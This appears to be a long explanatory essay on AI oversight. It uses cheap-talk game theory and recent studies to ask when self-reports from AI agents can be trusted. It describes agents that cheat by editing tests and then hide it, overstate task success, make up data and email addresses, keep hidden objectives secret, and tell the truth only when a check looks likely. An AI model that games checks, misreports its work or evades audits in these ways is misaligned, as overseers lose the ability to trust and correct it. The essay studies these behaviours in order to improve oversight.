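Suppose the quality of work averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. One agent knows the quality of its work and reports it as 0.2 higher. Another means well but judges its own work poorly, so its reports are right on average but have errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. A third always reports 0.8.

| Agent | Loss if the engineer believes it | Best correction | Loss after correction |
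|---|---|---|---|
| Oversells by 0.2 | 0.04 | Subtract 0.2 | 0 |
| Misjudges its work | 0.04 | Move halfway from the report to 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Always says 0.8 | 0.08 | Ignore the report | 0.04 |

A naive engineer loses as much to overselling as to ignorance, so she can't tell from her losses alone which she faces. She could tell by checking a few reports, because the overselling agent is too high by the same amount every time, while the agent that misjudges its work errs in both directions. Better incentives might stop the overselling, but they can't give an agent the ability to recognise bad code. Nothing the engineer learns about the third agent's habits will make its report of 0.8 informative.

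Models seem most likely to recite learned text when they are asked about themselves, because their training text is full of talk about what AI systems are like. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced such talk through the training of two model families, Pythia and OLMo 2, using 40 test items and about 90,000 generated continuations. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, made first-person talk as an AI the default. Preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, then suppressed other claims the model made about itself. Even then, the reports changed with the framing of the question and showed no dependence on the model's internal state. Šekrst is mainly concerned with whether models have minds, but the same worry applies to "I have no goal beyond this task". If a model with a hidden goal and a model without one learned that sentence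 from the same examples, an overseer would hear it from both.

Recited statements can also be unflattering. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an evaluation of lie detectors, Llama-3.3-70B was asked 40 questions about each of four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations. It claimed to have each trait in 7 or 8 of the 40 answers. Two Qwen models did so at most once in 40. The evaluation counts all of these claims as false confessions, which is a little harsh, since an ordinary language model may well invent some citations. Still, an overseer who counts confessions without knowing how often models confess falsely would overestimate how much misconduct she has found.

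### When doubt about the sender's knowledge helps

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a bullshitter, who neither knows nor cares what is true, is a greater enemy of truth than a liar. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) tests this claim in the standard game. The sender is probably informed and has the usual bias, b. Otherwise it is uninformed and wants either the highest or the lowest possible action. The receiver knows the odds but not which type of sender she faces. The sender can send one of two messages, "low" or "high".

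An uninformed sender that wants a high action always says "high", like an agent that never ran the tests but reports success. This makes "high" a weaker signal, so the receiver responds to it less strongly. For an informed sender just below the old cutoff for "high", that response now overshoots what it wants by less, so it switches to "high" and makes the message even vaguer. Srivastava and colleagues prove that the receiver and the informed sender are both worse off on average.

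An uninformed sender that wants a low action always says "low", like an agent that hasn't tested its code and recommends a full review regardless of quality. With a bias of 0.2 and only informed agents, "low" means work below 0.1, and the engineer responds with 0.05. Many agents with mediocre work say "high" to avoid that response. If a tenth of agents are uninformed and say "low", the message no longer proves the work is terrible, and she responds with 0.24. Informed agents with work of quality 0.2 are then willing to say "low", and the cutoff between the two messages rises to 0.23. The messages now divide the scale more evenly, so she learns more from them.

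These figures follow from the formulas in the paper:

| Senders | Cut at b = 0.1 | Receiver's loss | Cut at b = 0.2 | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All informed | 0.30 | 0.031 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 10% uninformed, say "high" | 0.28 | 0.040 | 0.09 | 0.064 |
| 10% uninformed, say "low" | 0.37 | 0.038 | 0.23 | 0.054 |

When a tenth of reports contain no information, the more even cut makes up for the loss at a bias of b = 0.2, so the receiver gains, but not at b = 0.1. By the same formulas, a small share of uninformed senders that say "low" helps her only if b is above 0.125. At b = 0.2, she benefits until a little over a quarter of senders are uninformed.

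The receiver can benefit even when uninformed senders want different things. If 5% always say "high" and 5% always say "low", the receiver's loss at b = 0.2 is 0.056, compared with 0.061 when all senders are informed. This mix also makes informative reports possible at some biases between 0.25 and 0.5, where senders would babble if all were informed. The effect resembles the benefit of garbled messages in *Noisy talk*, except that Srivastava and colleagues keep the number of messages at two.

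So Frankfurt's claim is too general, but the exception depends on the informed senders adjusting to the engineer's doubt. If they keep the old cutoff of 0.1, her loss rises from 0.061 to 0.073 when a tenth of the agents are uninformed and say "low". A deployed model with fixed weights won't adjust in this way, so ignorance in the other senders only increases its overseer's loss.

### Detecting an injected thought

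We need experiments to find out whether a language model is an informed sender about its own states, because in conversation a model can describe its inner workings fluently without having examined them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by changing the state himself. He recorded a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) when the prompt mentioned a particular word, then subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a pattern that represents the word's concept. He then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

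A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word for it, and named it correctly. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The standard Claude models made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a simple bias towards yes. Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail and may make up further details, such as how the thought "felt".

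If a model detects only 20% of injections, its silence gives an overseer very weak evidence that nothing was injected. When half of all trials contain an injection, "I notice nothing" lowers the probability of one from 50% to 44%. A positive report is much stronger evidence, but it is less reliable when the event is rare. Finding no false positives in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 3%. At that rate, if only one conversation in 100 contained a disturbance, about 94% of positive reports would be false.

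Another of Lindsey's experiments elicited something closer to a report on conduct. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it accepted the word as intended. The model's account of its intention therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the transcript. The experiment also shows how someone who can edit that state could make the account false.

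*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) investigates how such detection works in open models, mainly Gemma3-27B. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo, whose intermediate versions are published, first distinguished trials with an injection from trials without one after the preference optimisation stage. The study traced detection to features that respond to disturbances and switch off a second set of features, which otherwise produce the answer "no".

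Because of that default "no", the model reports less than it could. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusals, detection in Gemma rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. A small trained adjustment raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without adding false positives. A model may therefore deny an inner state out of habit, even when it has the information to report it. Post-training appears to teach both this habit and the ability to discriminate, so an overseer can't assume that a model that denies more than another has less to report.

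### What the critics dispute

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that models can detect injections but question what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's design, "something altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added a condition in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept, but nothing is injected into its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern, but they often labelled this prompt manipulation as an injected thought. Even when offered a separate answer for manipulation through text, they could not reliably tell the two apart.

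Models may also detect that a concept was injected without correctly identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports no false detections in 30 control trials with a Qwen model and 50 with a Llama model, but the models often named the wrong concept, frequently "apple".

Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which models learn to predict labels that researchers have computed from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did as well as the models. When the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. The models could therefore have passed the original tests by understanding the text, without introspecting.

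Singh and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves that models lack introspection. Their definition is also demanding, since it requires a model to represent its own states as states and not just react to them. An overseer could use self-reports that don't meet this definition, just as a smoke alarm is useful without any concept of fire, as long as it doesn't also go off for steam. By that standard, the failure to distinguish a strange prompt from a strange internal state is the more serious criticism, because an overseer would respond to the two very differently.

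### Could an outsider report as well?

A model has privileged access when it has information about itself that an outside observer could not get by studying its inputs and outputs. A good test is to train two models on the same data about one of them and see which predicts that model better. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran this test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using predictions of how a model's answers would change if the prompt were different. Training made each model much better at predicting itself, but the other model predicted it just as well after the same training.

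The same thing happens when models report their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting. Another model that read the same text could guess the temperature equally well. Other results are more favourable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

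Self-knowledge can also lag behind ability. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models in training learned to make decisions well long before they could report faithfully on how they made them, and the faithful reports then appeared quite suddenly. A model may therefore be good at its task but still an uninformed sender, and a later version of it may be an informed one.

When the agent has no privileged access, the engineer loses nothing by asking another model to describe it. The other model has no incentive to get the work accepted, though it may have its own biases. It makes sense to ask the agent itself about facts that only it has. For a coding agent, these are often facts about a job that nobody else kept records of.

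### Training a model to own up

If a model conceals something it knows, training might change what it says. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues about school-level facts. In half, the model gives a false answer and then says it was false when the user asks. In the other half, the model answers correctly and confirms the answer. The training covers both turns, so the model learns to give false answers as well as to admit them.

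Li and colleagues then tested it on four long tasks unrelated to school facts. In one, the agent booked travel for conference visitors. Its system prompt, the instructions from whoever runs the agent, required it to use only one expensive airline and keep this secret. After each task, they asked the agent whether it had a hidden objective and, if so, what it was.

| | Before training | After training |
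|---|---|---|
| Detection score (F1) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the objective revealed | 0% | 28–100%, depending on the task |
| Obeys the system prompt when the user contradicts it | 72% | 61% |

The F1 score is high only if the model admits most hidden objectives and most of its admissions are true. When the agent had no hidden objective, it falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases. In three of the four tasks, the results held even when the system prompt supplied an innocent objective to confess to instead.

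The training changed what the agent said, but the agent pursued the hidden objectives as successfully as before. It also confessed to its instructions whether or not it had succeeded in following them. The result in the last row of the table is weaker evidence because the agent had been told to keep quiet, so it would also confess more if training had made it worse at following instructions. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main cause. A bigger limitation is that the model could read the objectives in its prompt, whereas a model may be unable to describe an aim it acquired in training.

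*Introspection Adapters* (2026) addresses that gap. Its method starts with many copies of a model, each trained to have one known behaviour, such as answering mathematics questions correctly only after a password. It then trains a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. The adapter is meant to work on models whose behaviour nobody knows, so the tests use copies left out of the adapter's training.

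### Paying for the report separately

OpenAI's "confessions" method, by Joglekar and colleagues, changes the model's incentive to be honest. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model gives its answer and then writes a separate confession, and the reward for honesty does not depend on how well it did the task.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for passing the tests by cheating if nobody notices, and another 0.5 for confessing honestly. If the same grader reads both the work and the confession and withdraws the task reward from cheats, the agent gets 0.5 for confessing and 1 for staying silent, so training favours silence. If the confession can't affect the task reward, the agent gets 1.5 for confessing and 1 for staying silent. In the sender-receiver game, separating the rewards brings the confession's bias close to zero. It doesn't discourage cheating, because the agent still keeps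 the task reward. It also depends on the judge that scores the confession, because a judge that can't recognise omissions will reward incomplete confessions.

Joglekar and colleagues report that models trained this way rarely failed to confess misbehaviour. The training helped only modestly, however, because GPT-5-Thinking already confessed fairly well when asked.

*Split Personality Training* goes further by putting the honest reporter in an adapter that stays off while the main model works. Training the reporter therefore can't change the main model's ordinary behaviour, whereas confession training adjusts the same weights that do the task. Li and colleagues tried something similar by having their trained model answer questions about transcripts from the untrained GPT-4.1. The trained model still detected most hidden objectives but revealed fewer details, and an innocent cover story now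 misled it.

### Was there any dishonesty to remove?

A researcher at Anthropic whose group has tried similar methods objects that such training makes a model more honest only if it covers situations where the model would otherwise have lied. If a model already says that elephants are larger than mice, training it on a thousand more examples of saying so will not stop it from lying in other situations.

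Li and colleagues' full method, which trains a model both to give false answers and to admit them, seems to work by creating some dishonesty and then training it away. The best evidence for this comes from variations on their experiment. GPT-4.1 was already almost perfectly honest about whether its previous answer was true, but training it only to give false answers cut the accuracy of its admissions from 99% to 72%. When they trained it only on the admissions, detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks and the model revealed no details on any of them.

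They also used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong while apparently believing its answers. Teaching the model to call those answers false, which was correct, removed most of the benefit, while teaching it to stand by them restored much of the benefit. The habit of saying what it believed was therefore what carried over to other tasks, and teaching it to make correct statements that it did not believe was no substitute.

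Results from the Anthropic group support the same conclusion. Training a model to report honestly in situations where it had been dishonest raised its average honesty from 27% to 52% in five unfamiliar tests, three of which used models that researchers had taught to lie. But a special output block reserved for honest statements worked no better than making the assistant more honest in general, and the same lies appeared in the block as in the rest of the model's output.

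The objection applies most strongly to confessions, because OpenAI trained them in ordinary settings that gave the model no obvious reason to confess falsely. The OpenAI team reviewed the inaccurate confessions and found no deliberate omissions before or after the training, so the model may only have become more thorough. The team accepts this possibility but points to another experiment, in which a model learned to trick a weak grader about how many words it had written per line. As the model used the trick more often, the grader caught it less often, while the confessions came to admit it almost every time. Real training rewards many such tricks, so confession training might find enough dishonesty to correct without anyone planting it. Nobody has yet run the same experiment without the confession training, and the critic suspects that the model would have admitted the trick anyway.

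Until that comparison is made, the objection seems right about what the results prove. An engineer would still benefit from more thorough confessions, since a careless omission harms her as much as a deliberate one. But thoroughness does not protect her if the agent later has a reason to conceal something.

### Agents at work

Outside the laboratory, nobody controls what the sender knows, so the causes of a false report become hard to separate. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes AI Village, a long-running project in which agents with their own computers pursue open-ended goals. In two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false statements, and only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

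The charity Heifer International politely declined to use a tool the agents had built. One agent told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Over dozens of emails, this grew into a claim that Heifer was deploying it worldwide. The agent that wrote this had both the rejection and the other agent's claim in its memory. Tekofsky found no case in which an agent's written reasoning stated an intention to lie. She describes the pattern as something like doublethink, and it is hard to tell from outside whether such an agent is strategic or uninformed.

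An agent that knows a claim is false can also come to believe it. OpenAI's o3 often made up placeholder data when it couldn't find the real data, saved it to memory, and later appeared to forget that it was fake. From then on, its reports about the data were sincere but wrong. Not every model made such errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only seven emails, but all were truthful. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

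More recent studies of coding agents show more clearly which way the errors go. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts 339 false or unsupported claims into eleven types, and 69.3% of them overstate success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents had to build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program that differed from every version it had run. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. This fits the yes-or-no game, in which a "no" is always believable, but 21 reports are too few to rule out an error rate of up to about 13%.

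Training is a plausible explanation. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) argues that as tasks get harder, doing the work takes more effort, while claiming to have done it still takes little. A grader who can't see the whole job may rate an honest account of partial work below a false claim of success. The study did not test this explanation, but it notes that OpenAI blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts which looked successful. OpenAI thus attributes the bias b to graders that were too easily fooled.

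*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate ignorance from concealment. Ozer and Nti wrote 20 small coding tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. Five models worked on each task under six conditions, for a total of 600 episodes. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. The other three cheated by editing the test or writing code to satisfy it: GPT-5.6 Sol in 86% of its episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%.

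The three models that cheated disclosed the conflict clearly in only 27% of cases, although they recognised it in their written reasoning in 95%. In at least 68% of cases, then, the model noticed the conflict but did not clearly disclose it, so ignorance can explain only a small part of the failure to disclose. Asking in advance would not have helped either, because GPT-5.6 Sol never said in an earlier part of the study that it would take a shortcut.

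### Is there a usable honest share?

To decide whether to trust a "yes," an engineer needs to know what share of faults agents admit. Her loss is the same whether they hide the rest or fail to notice them. The share admitted is the share of agents that are honest multiplied by the share of their own faults that honest agents notice. Honesty training can raise the share of honest agents, but it can't make them notice more faults. If 80% of agents are honest but notice only three quarters of their faults, they admit 60% of all faults, just below the 62.5% that the engineer needed in the original yes-or-no example.

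The experiments give some rough values for the product:

| Setting | What the model could admit | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Three models that cheated on contradictory tests | The conflict | 27% |
| Agents that built other agents | Incomplete work, according to the records | About 70% (21 of 30) |
| GPT-4.1 under orders to keep a secret | A hidden objective | 0%, and nearly all after training |

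The second figure rests on the assumption that the nine contradicted reports and the 21 admissions cover the faults that the records show. It leaves out faults that nobody noticed, and with so few reports the true share could be anywhere from about 52% to 83%. The first figure comes from tasks that were impossible to do honestly, and it doesn't cover the two Claude models, which had no cheating to disclose. It also depends heavily on the instructions. Adding one sentence saying that the specification takes priority over the tests eliminated cheating in all 280 further episodes.

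Language models have no single honest share, so an engineer can't look one up for the model she uses. But even a range as wide as 27% to 83% settles some decisions. If 90% of the work is correct and a faulty job costs ten times what a correct one earns, believing every "yes" is profitable as long as agents admit more than 10% of their faults, and every figure in the range exceeds that. If only 60% of the work is correct, agents must admit more than 85% of their faults, which is above the whole range. With the original stakes, the threshold is 62.5%, which falls inside the range, so she would have to measure the share herself.

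## What an overseer can do to get more information

If agents admit so few of their faults that a "yes" isn't worth acting on, the engineer can still change the conditions under which they report. She or the developer can check a sample of reports, penalise false ones, question a second agent, or give the reports less influence on what happens next.

### Making lies costly

A report stops being cheap talk once lying has a direct downside for the sender. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such a downside to Crawford and Sobel's game. The downside may be a penalty after an audit, the work of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying. A developer training a coding agent could deduct reward whenever the agent's reported score differs from the measured quality.

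Suppose the cost is c times the squared inflation and the scale has no limits. If a sophisticated engineer subtracts k from every report, the agent's loss from message m is

(m − k − x − b)² + c(m − x)².

Differentiating and requiring that m = x + k be the agent's best message gives −b + ck = 0, so k = b/c. Doubling the penalty coefficient c halves the inflation k. The agent still exaggerates, as in the game with naive receivers, because a sophisticated engineer discounts even a true report. The agent's total penalty is c(b/c)² = b²/c, so it loses less when c is higher. With b = 0.1, it loses 0.02 when c is 0.5 and 0.0025 when c is 4.

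On a scale from 0 to 1, no penalty makes every agent reveal its quality, however large c is. Kartik shows that reports start out truthful at the bottom and inflation then grows towards b/c, so the reports reach 1 before the quality does. Agents above some cutoff all report 1. His formulas give these values for b = 0.1 when every quality is equally likely:

| Cost c | Inflation just below the cutoff | Reports reveal quality up to | Sophisticated receiver's loss |
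|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | nowhere | 0.031 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.96 | below 0.0001 |

A mild penalty removes most of the information loss. With a penalty of c = 0.25, the engineer loses about half of what she would lose by letting the agent make the decision itself. Naive engineers need a much harsher penalty because their error is still the full amount by which the agent inflates its report. Engineers also need a harsher penalty when the agent is strongly biased. If b = 1, so that the agent wants even worthless code treated as perfect, the engineer learns nothing from its reports unless c exceeds 0.75.

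The main weakness is that somebody has to know the true quality to set the penalty. A penalty based on accuracy also punishes honest mistakes, and one that applies only to false statements gives the agent a reason to be vague ("the code looks good"). Kartik considers senders who can make vague but true statements without penalty. The equilibrium survives if the receiver assumes the worst that each statement allows, treating "between 0.5 and 0.9" as 0.5. That is sensible if the agent knows the quality, but unfair if it is unsure.

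### Checking some of the reports

Random checks are one way to impose such a cost. If the engineer checks a share p of reports and the fine is F times the squared inflation, the agent's expected cost is pF times the squared inflation, so c = pF. Checking one report in ten with F = 10 is therefore as effective as checking half of them with F = 2.

For yes-or-no reports, suppose a false "yes" gains the agent 1 if nobody checks it and costs the agent 5 if a check exposes it. On average the lie earns

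(1 − p) − 5p = 1 − 6p,

which is negative once she checks more than one report in six. She only needs to check the yeses. In the usual example, where 60% of work is correct, a deterred agent says yes to 60 jobs in 100 and she checks slightly more than ten of them. Her gain of 60 covers the checks as long as each costs her less than 6. Without deterrence she would have to review all 100 jobs to earn the same 60, which pays only if a review costs less than 0.6.

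When checks deter the agent from lying, they stop finding lies, and the overseer is tempted to skip them. Suppose each check lowers her payoff by 0.2 and exposing a false "yes" raises it by 4. Checking is then worthwhile only if at least 5% of yeses are false. If she can't commit to a schedule, the agent lies about 8% of its faults, just often enough to keep her willing to check one report in six. Her payoff is 0.47 per job, compared with 0.58 if she could commit to checking at the same rate.

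If checks miss some faults, the overseer has to check more often. The checking rate times the share of faults that a check finds must exceed one sixth. If a check finds half of all faults, she must check more than one report in three, and if it finds fewer than one in six, even checking every report won't deter the agent. Some faults are also harder to find than others. Suppose she checks half of the reports, and a check always finds a crash but finds only 10% of security holes. On average, the agent then loses by falsely claiming that the code runs but still gains by falsely claiming that it is secure. Training on such checks would teach an agent to be honest about the faults that checks are likely to find.

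An agent with even a rough hint of when a check is coming can tell the truth then and lie the rest of the time. Suppose 30% of jobs look like tests, and the overseer checks 70% of those but only 5% of the others. She checks about a quarter of all reports, well above one sixth, yet the agent gains by lying on every faulty job that doesn't look like a test. Her records would also make the agent look more honest than it is, because it tells the truth on 86% of the faulty jobs she checks but on only 30% of all faulty jobs. She can remove the hint by choosing which jobs to check after the reports have arrived, but a developer whose test environment looks different from real work doesn't have that option.

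An overseer has to apply the penalty to an AI system during training. Penalizing a deployed model with fixed weights has no effect unless its instructions mention the penalty and it responds to them. Checks on deployed models still catch faults and measure honesty, but they change the model's behaviour only if the results are used to train the next version.

### Asking a second agent

When two agents know the same fact, an overseer can compare their reports and threaten to do something both agents would dislike if the reports disagree. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini 1999, an early draft) explains that this threat would make truthful reports easy to obtain if she could commit to it. But once the reports disagree, she would rather act on her best guess than carry out the threat. When the fact is a single number, equilibria that reveal it completely rely on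 contrived beliefs about such disagreements, and they break down if the agents occasionally make mistakes.

The result changes when the state has two parts. Battaglini recalls that when the US House of Representatives debated the Clean Air Act in 1977, supporters of tighter rules talked about health and the environment, while the car industry talked almost entirely about jobs. The House could learn from both because each side was biased on only part of the question.

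Here is a made-up example of how the receiver, an engineer, can exploit this. A piece of code scores 0.5 on functionality and 0.4 on security, and two agents know both numbers. Agent A wants the engineer to overrate functionality by 0.2 and security by 0.1. Agent B wants her to overrate functionality by 0.1 and security by 0.2. She asks A for functionality plus twice security, which is 1.3, and B for twice functionality plus security, which is 1.4. She can then solve for both numbers.

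If A overstates its answer by 0.3, the overseer concludes that functionality is 0.4 and security is 0.6. This raises the number A cares less about and lowers the other, so the squared distance between her estimate and what A wants doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. Understating by 0.3 also doubles it. She chose the questions so that, given B's answer, A can move her estimate only in directions that don't help A, and the same holds for B.

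Neither agent would gain by lying even if both biases were ten times as large. The published version, Battaglini (2002), states that with more than one sender and more than one dimension, full revelation is generically possible even when the conflict of interest is arbitrarily large. With squared losses, this requires that neither agent's bias be a multiple of the other's. However, the engineer has to know the direction of each bias to choose her questions, and with an AI system she often doesn't.

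Two senders can also reveal a single number almost completely if the scale is long compared with their biases. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, divide the scale into many small cells and give each a two-digit label, arranged so that cells sharing a digit are far apart. One sender reports the first digit and the other reports the second.

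If a scale from 0 to 1 is divided into 100 cells, the cell containing 0.345 might be labeled 4–7, with the nearest other labels ending in 7 at around 0.255 and 0.435. An agent that reports the first digit and has a bias of 0.02 wants the engineer to choose 0.365. If it reports truthfully, she chooses 0.345, which misses by 0.02. If it lies, the best it can get is 0.435, which misses by 0.07. The engineer's loss is about 0.00001, compared with 0.0065 in the most informative equilibrium with one such agent.

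Every pair of digits is a valid label, so an occasional mistake by one agent sends the overseer to the wrong part of the scale but doesn't produce a contradiction that she has to interpret. The scheme can handle rare, large mistakes but not constant small ones, because two agents that see slightly different values near a boundary may report digits from neighbouring cells. If 0.355 has the label 5–8, for example, the pair 4–8 could point to 0.445. To handle constant small errors, Ambrus and Lu need a mediator or a second round of messages.

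### Two senders in the laboratory

*Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2011) tested Battaglini's idea on 260 students in Taiwan. The state had two dimensions, left or right and up or down, and all four combinations were equally likely. Each sender's interests conflicted with the receiver's overall, but one sender had reason to be truthful about left or right and the other about up or down.

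In the last 30 of 50 rounds, receivers identified the state 73% of the time with two senders and 45% with one. Theory predicts 50% with one sender, because the receiver learns only half of the answer. Receivers worked out which sender to believe about each part of the answer. When the first sender recommended "left, down" and the second "right, up", they chose left and up 84% of the time.

Lai and colleagues then allowed each sender to say only one word, and in one version they removed the combination of right and down. If a receiver in that version heard "right" from one sender and "down" from the other, she knew that somebody had lied. To keep both senders truthful, she has to respond with left and up at least half the time, which punishes the liar, even though neither message supports that choice. No receiver did this in the last 30 rounds. They split almost evenly between the two combinations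 that were possible if only one sender had lied. Both senders told the truth and the receiver acted on it in 60% of rounds, compared with 80% when all four combinations were possible.

Lai and colleagues classed 19 of the 44 senders in this version (43%) as honest because these senders told the truth more than 70% of the time in the one state where lying paid. The researchers therefore added honest senders to the model. In the resulting equilibrium, strategic senders lie in that state and the receiver guesses which of the two messages is false.

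This equilibrium's predictions are close to the data. In a third of rounds neither sender gains by lying, and in the rest exactly one does. If 43% of senders are honest, both messages should be true in 62% of rounds, and lucky guesses should raise the share of correct choices to 81%. The observed figures were 60% and 78%. If no senders were honest, the predictions would be 33% and 67%. The 43% was estimated from the same data, so the close match is not an independent test, but assuming some senders are honest still explains the results much better than assuming all are purely strategic.

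A later version of the study, Lai, Lim and Wang (2014), adds games in which a sender's favourite action sometimes has nothing in common with the receiver's. Senders told the truth less often in those cases, but limiting each sender to one dimension largely restored truth-telling. The limit did not help when the equilibrium relied on implausible responses, as in the version with three combinations. This favours an overseer with two agents asking each a narrow question rather than asking both for a full assessment.

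### Why copies of one model are poor witnesses

A second copy of the same model, though convenient, would probably not work as the second agent in Battaglini's method. The two copies presumably have the same bias, so there is no question on which one copy's bias offsets the other's, as the method requires.

The two-digit scheme can fail when the agents are copies of the same model. It seems safer because it allows equal biases, but it assumes that each agent takes the other's report as given, so that neither can gain by lying alone. Copies apply the same reporting habit, so they lie together. If training has taught the model to report the digits for x + 0.02, both copies do so, the digits fit together, and the engineer gets exactly the inflated number that the model was trained to convey.

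Even unbiased copies of a model may overlook the same faults. Suppose a reviewing agent misses 30% of faults and never rejects correct work. If 60% of work is correct, one approval raises the probability that a job is correct to 83%. Approval by two independent reviewers raises it to 94%, because both miss only 9% of faults. If the second reviewer is a copy that automatically repeats the first one's oversight 80% of the time and judges independently otherwise, two approvals raise it to only 85%. These rates are invented. To measure the real overlap, an overseer can give both copies work with known faults and count how often they miss the same ones. A model from another developer is probably a better second reviewer, though similar training data may give it some of the same blind spots.

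### True statements that steer the judge

In AI debate, a proposal for overseeing systems more capable than their overseers, a second agent attacks the first one's claims, and the judge only has to settle the points on which they disagree. Even if this works perfectly, the winning agent can still choose among many true arguments. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies how it could use that choice.

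For example, an engineer might have two agents debate whether a module is ready to merge. The verdict is right and every claim is true, but the winner took all its evidence from parts of the module that use one company's software library and left out facts about that library's failures. The engineer later picks the library for her next project. Asking the agents to be honest would not have prevented this.

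Holland and colleagues analyse a mathematical model of debate in which one agent reports a probability for each step of a long computation. Its opponent can challenge a report, and the judge then tests that single step by sampling. Sampling is imprecise, so the judge has to tolerate small deviations. The first agent can adjust each report within that tolerance and still win, and these adjustments can reveal information about a hidden question that the debate was not about. Each report reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

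The paper's partial remedy is to have the opponent look for a consistent bias across several rounds, since a deviation too small to notice in one round becomes visible when it repeats. This requires more work from the judge and limits only the strategy the paper studied. The paper also measures the information a debate reveals, whether or not the judge notices it or changes her mind, so the measure doesn't show how far real people could be steered.

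### Reacting less

The engineer can also reduce what agents gain from exaggerating by committing in advance to respond weakly to their reports. This is the main proposal in Frankel and Kartik. In their numerical example, a receiver who keeps re-estimating her rule instead of committing to one settles on a weight of 0.68.

Part of the overseer's loss comes from information missing from the reports, and the rest comes from not making the best use of them. At a weight of 0.68, the second part is zero and the first is 0.318. If she lowers the weight to 0.65, senders inflate less and the first part falls to 0.297, while the second rises only to 0.004. Lowering the weight further keeps reducing her total loss until the weight reaches 0.59, where the total is 0.289.

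Weaker reactions help even in the extreme case of mixed inflation, where honest agents deliver work of quality 0.8 and the others deliver 0.6 but inflate it to 0.8. If the engineer commits to a weight of one half on the reports, the inflation also halves, so the reports are 0.8 and 0.7. After adding the best constant, she treats the work as 0.725 and 0.675. Her mean squared error is 0.0056, compared with 0.01 when the reports were identical.

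But she now knows from a report of 0.7 that the work is really 0.6, and she has committed to treating it as 0.675. Using 0.6 instead would remove her error entirely, until the agents came to expect it and inflated more. She faces a similar but smaller temptation to break her commitment in Frankel and Kartik's example. After committing to a weight of 0.59, she could cut her loss from 0.29 to 0.26 by switching to 0.74. Once senders adjusted to the new weight, her loss would rise to 0.37.

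Competition makes the commitment even harder. A bank that relies less on credit scores than its rivals do bears the cost alone, while borrowers keep gaming their scores because other banks still use them. An engineer who is one of thousands of users is in the same position. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government might have to intervene in such markets. They also cite work by Ball on an intermediary that combines the data into a single score before the decision maker sees it. A company could similarly show its engineers only a coarse rating, so that they aren't tempted to use the underlying details.

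If all agents inflate equally, reacting less to their reports only adds error. An agent that aims for x + b will also exaggerate more to make up for a weak response.

AI systems may make one part of this easier because, unlike a human sender, a deployed model with fixed weights would not adjust once the receiver's restraint ended. A developer could therefore let self-reports have little or no effect on reward during training, as in the separately rewarded confessions, and overseers could then rely fully on the reports after deployment. This would work only if the overseers' reactions don't affect the next round of training and the model doesn't report differently when it can tell that somebody will act on its reports.
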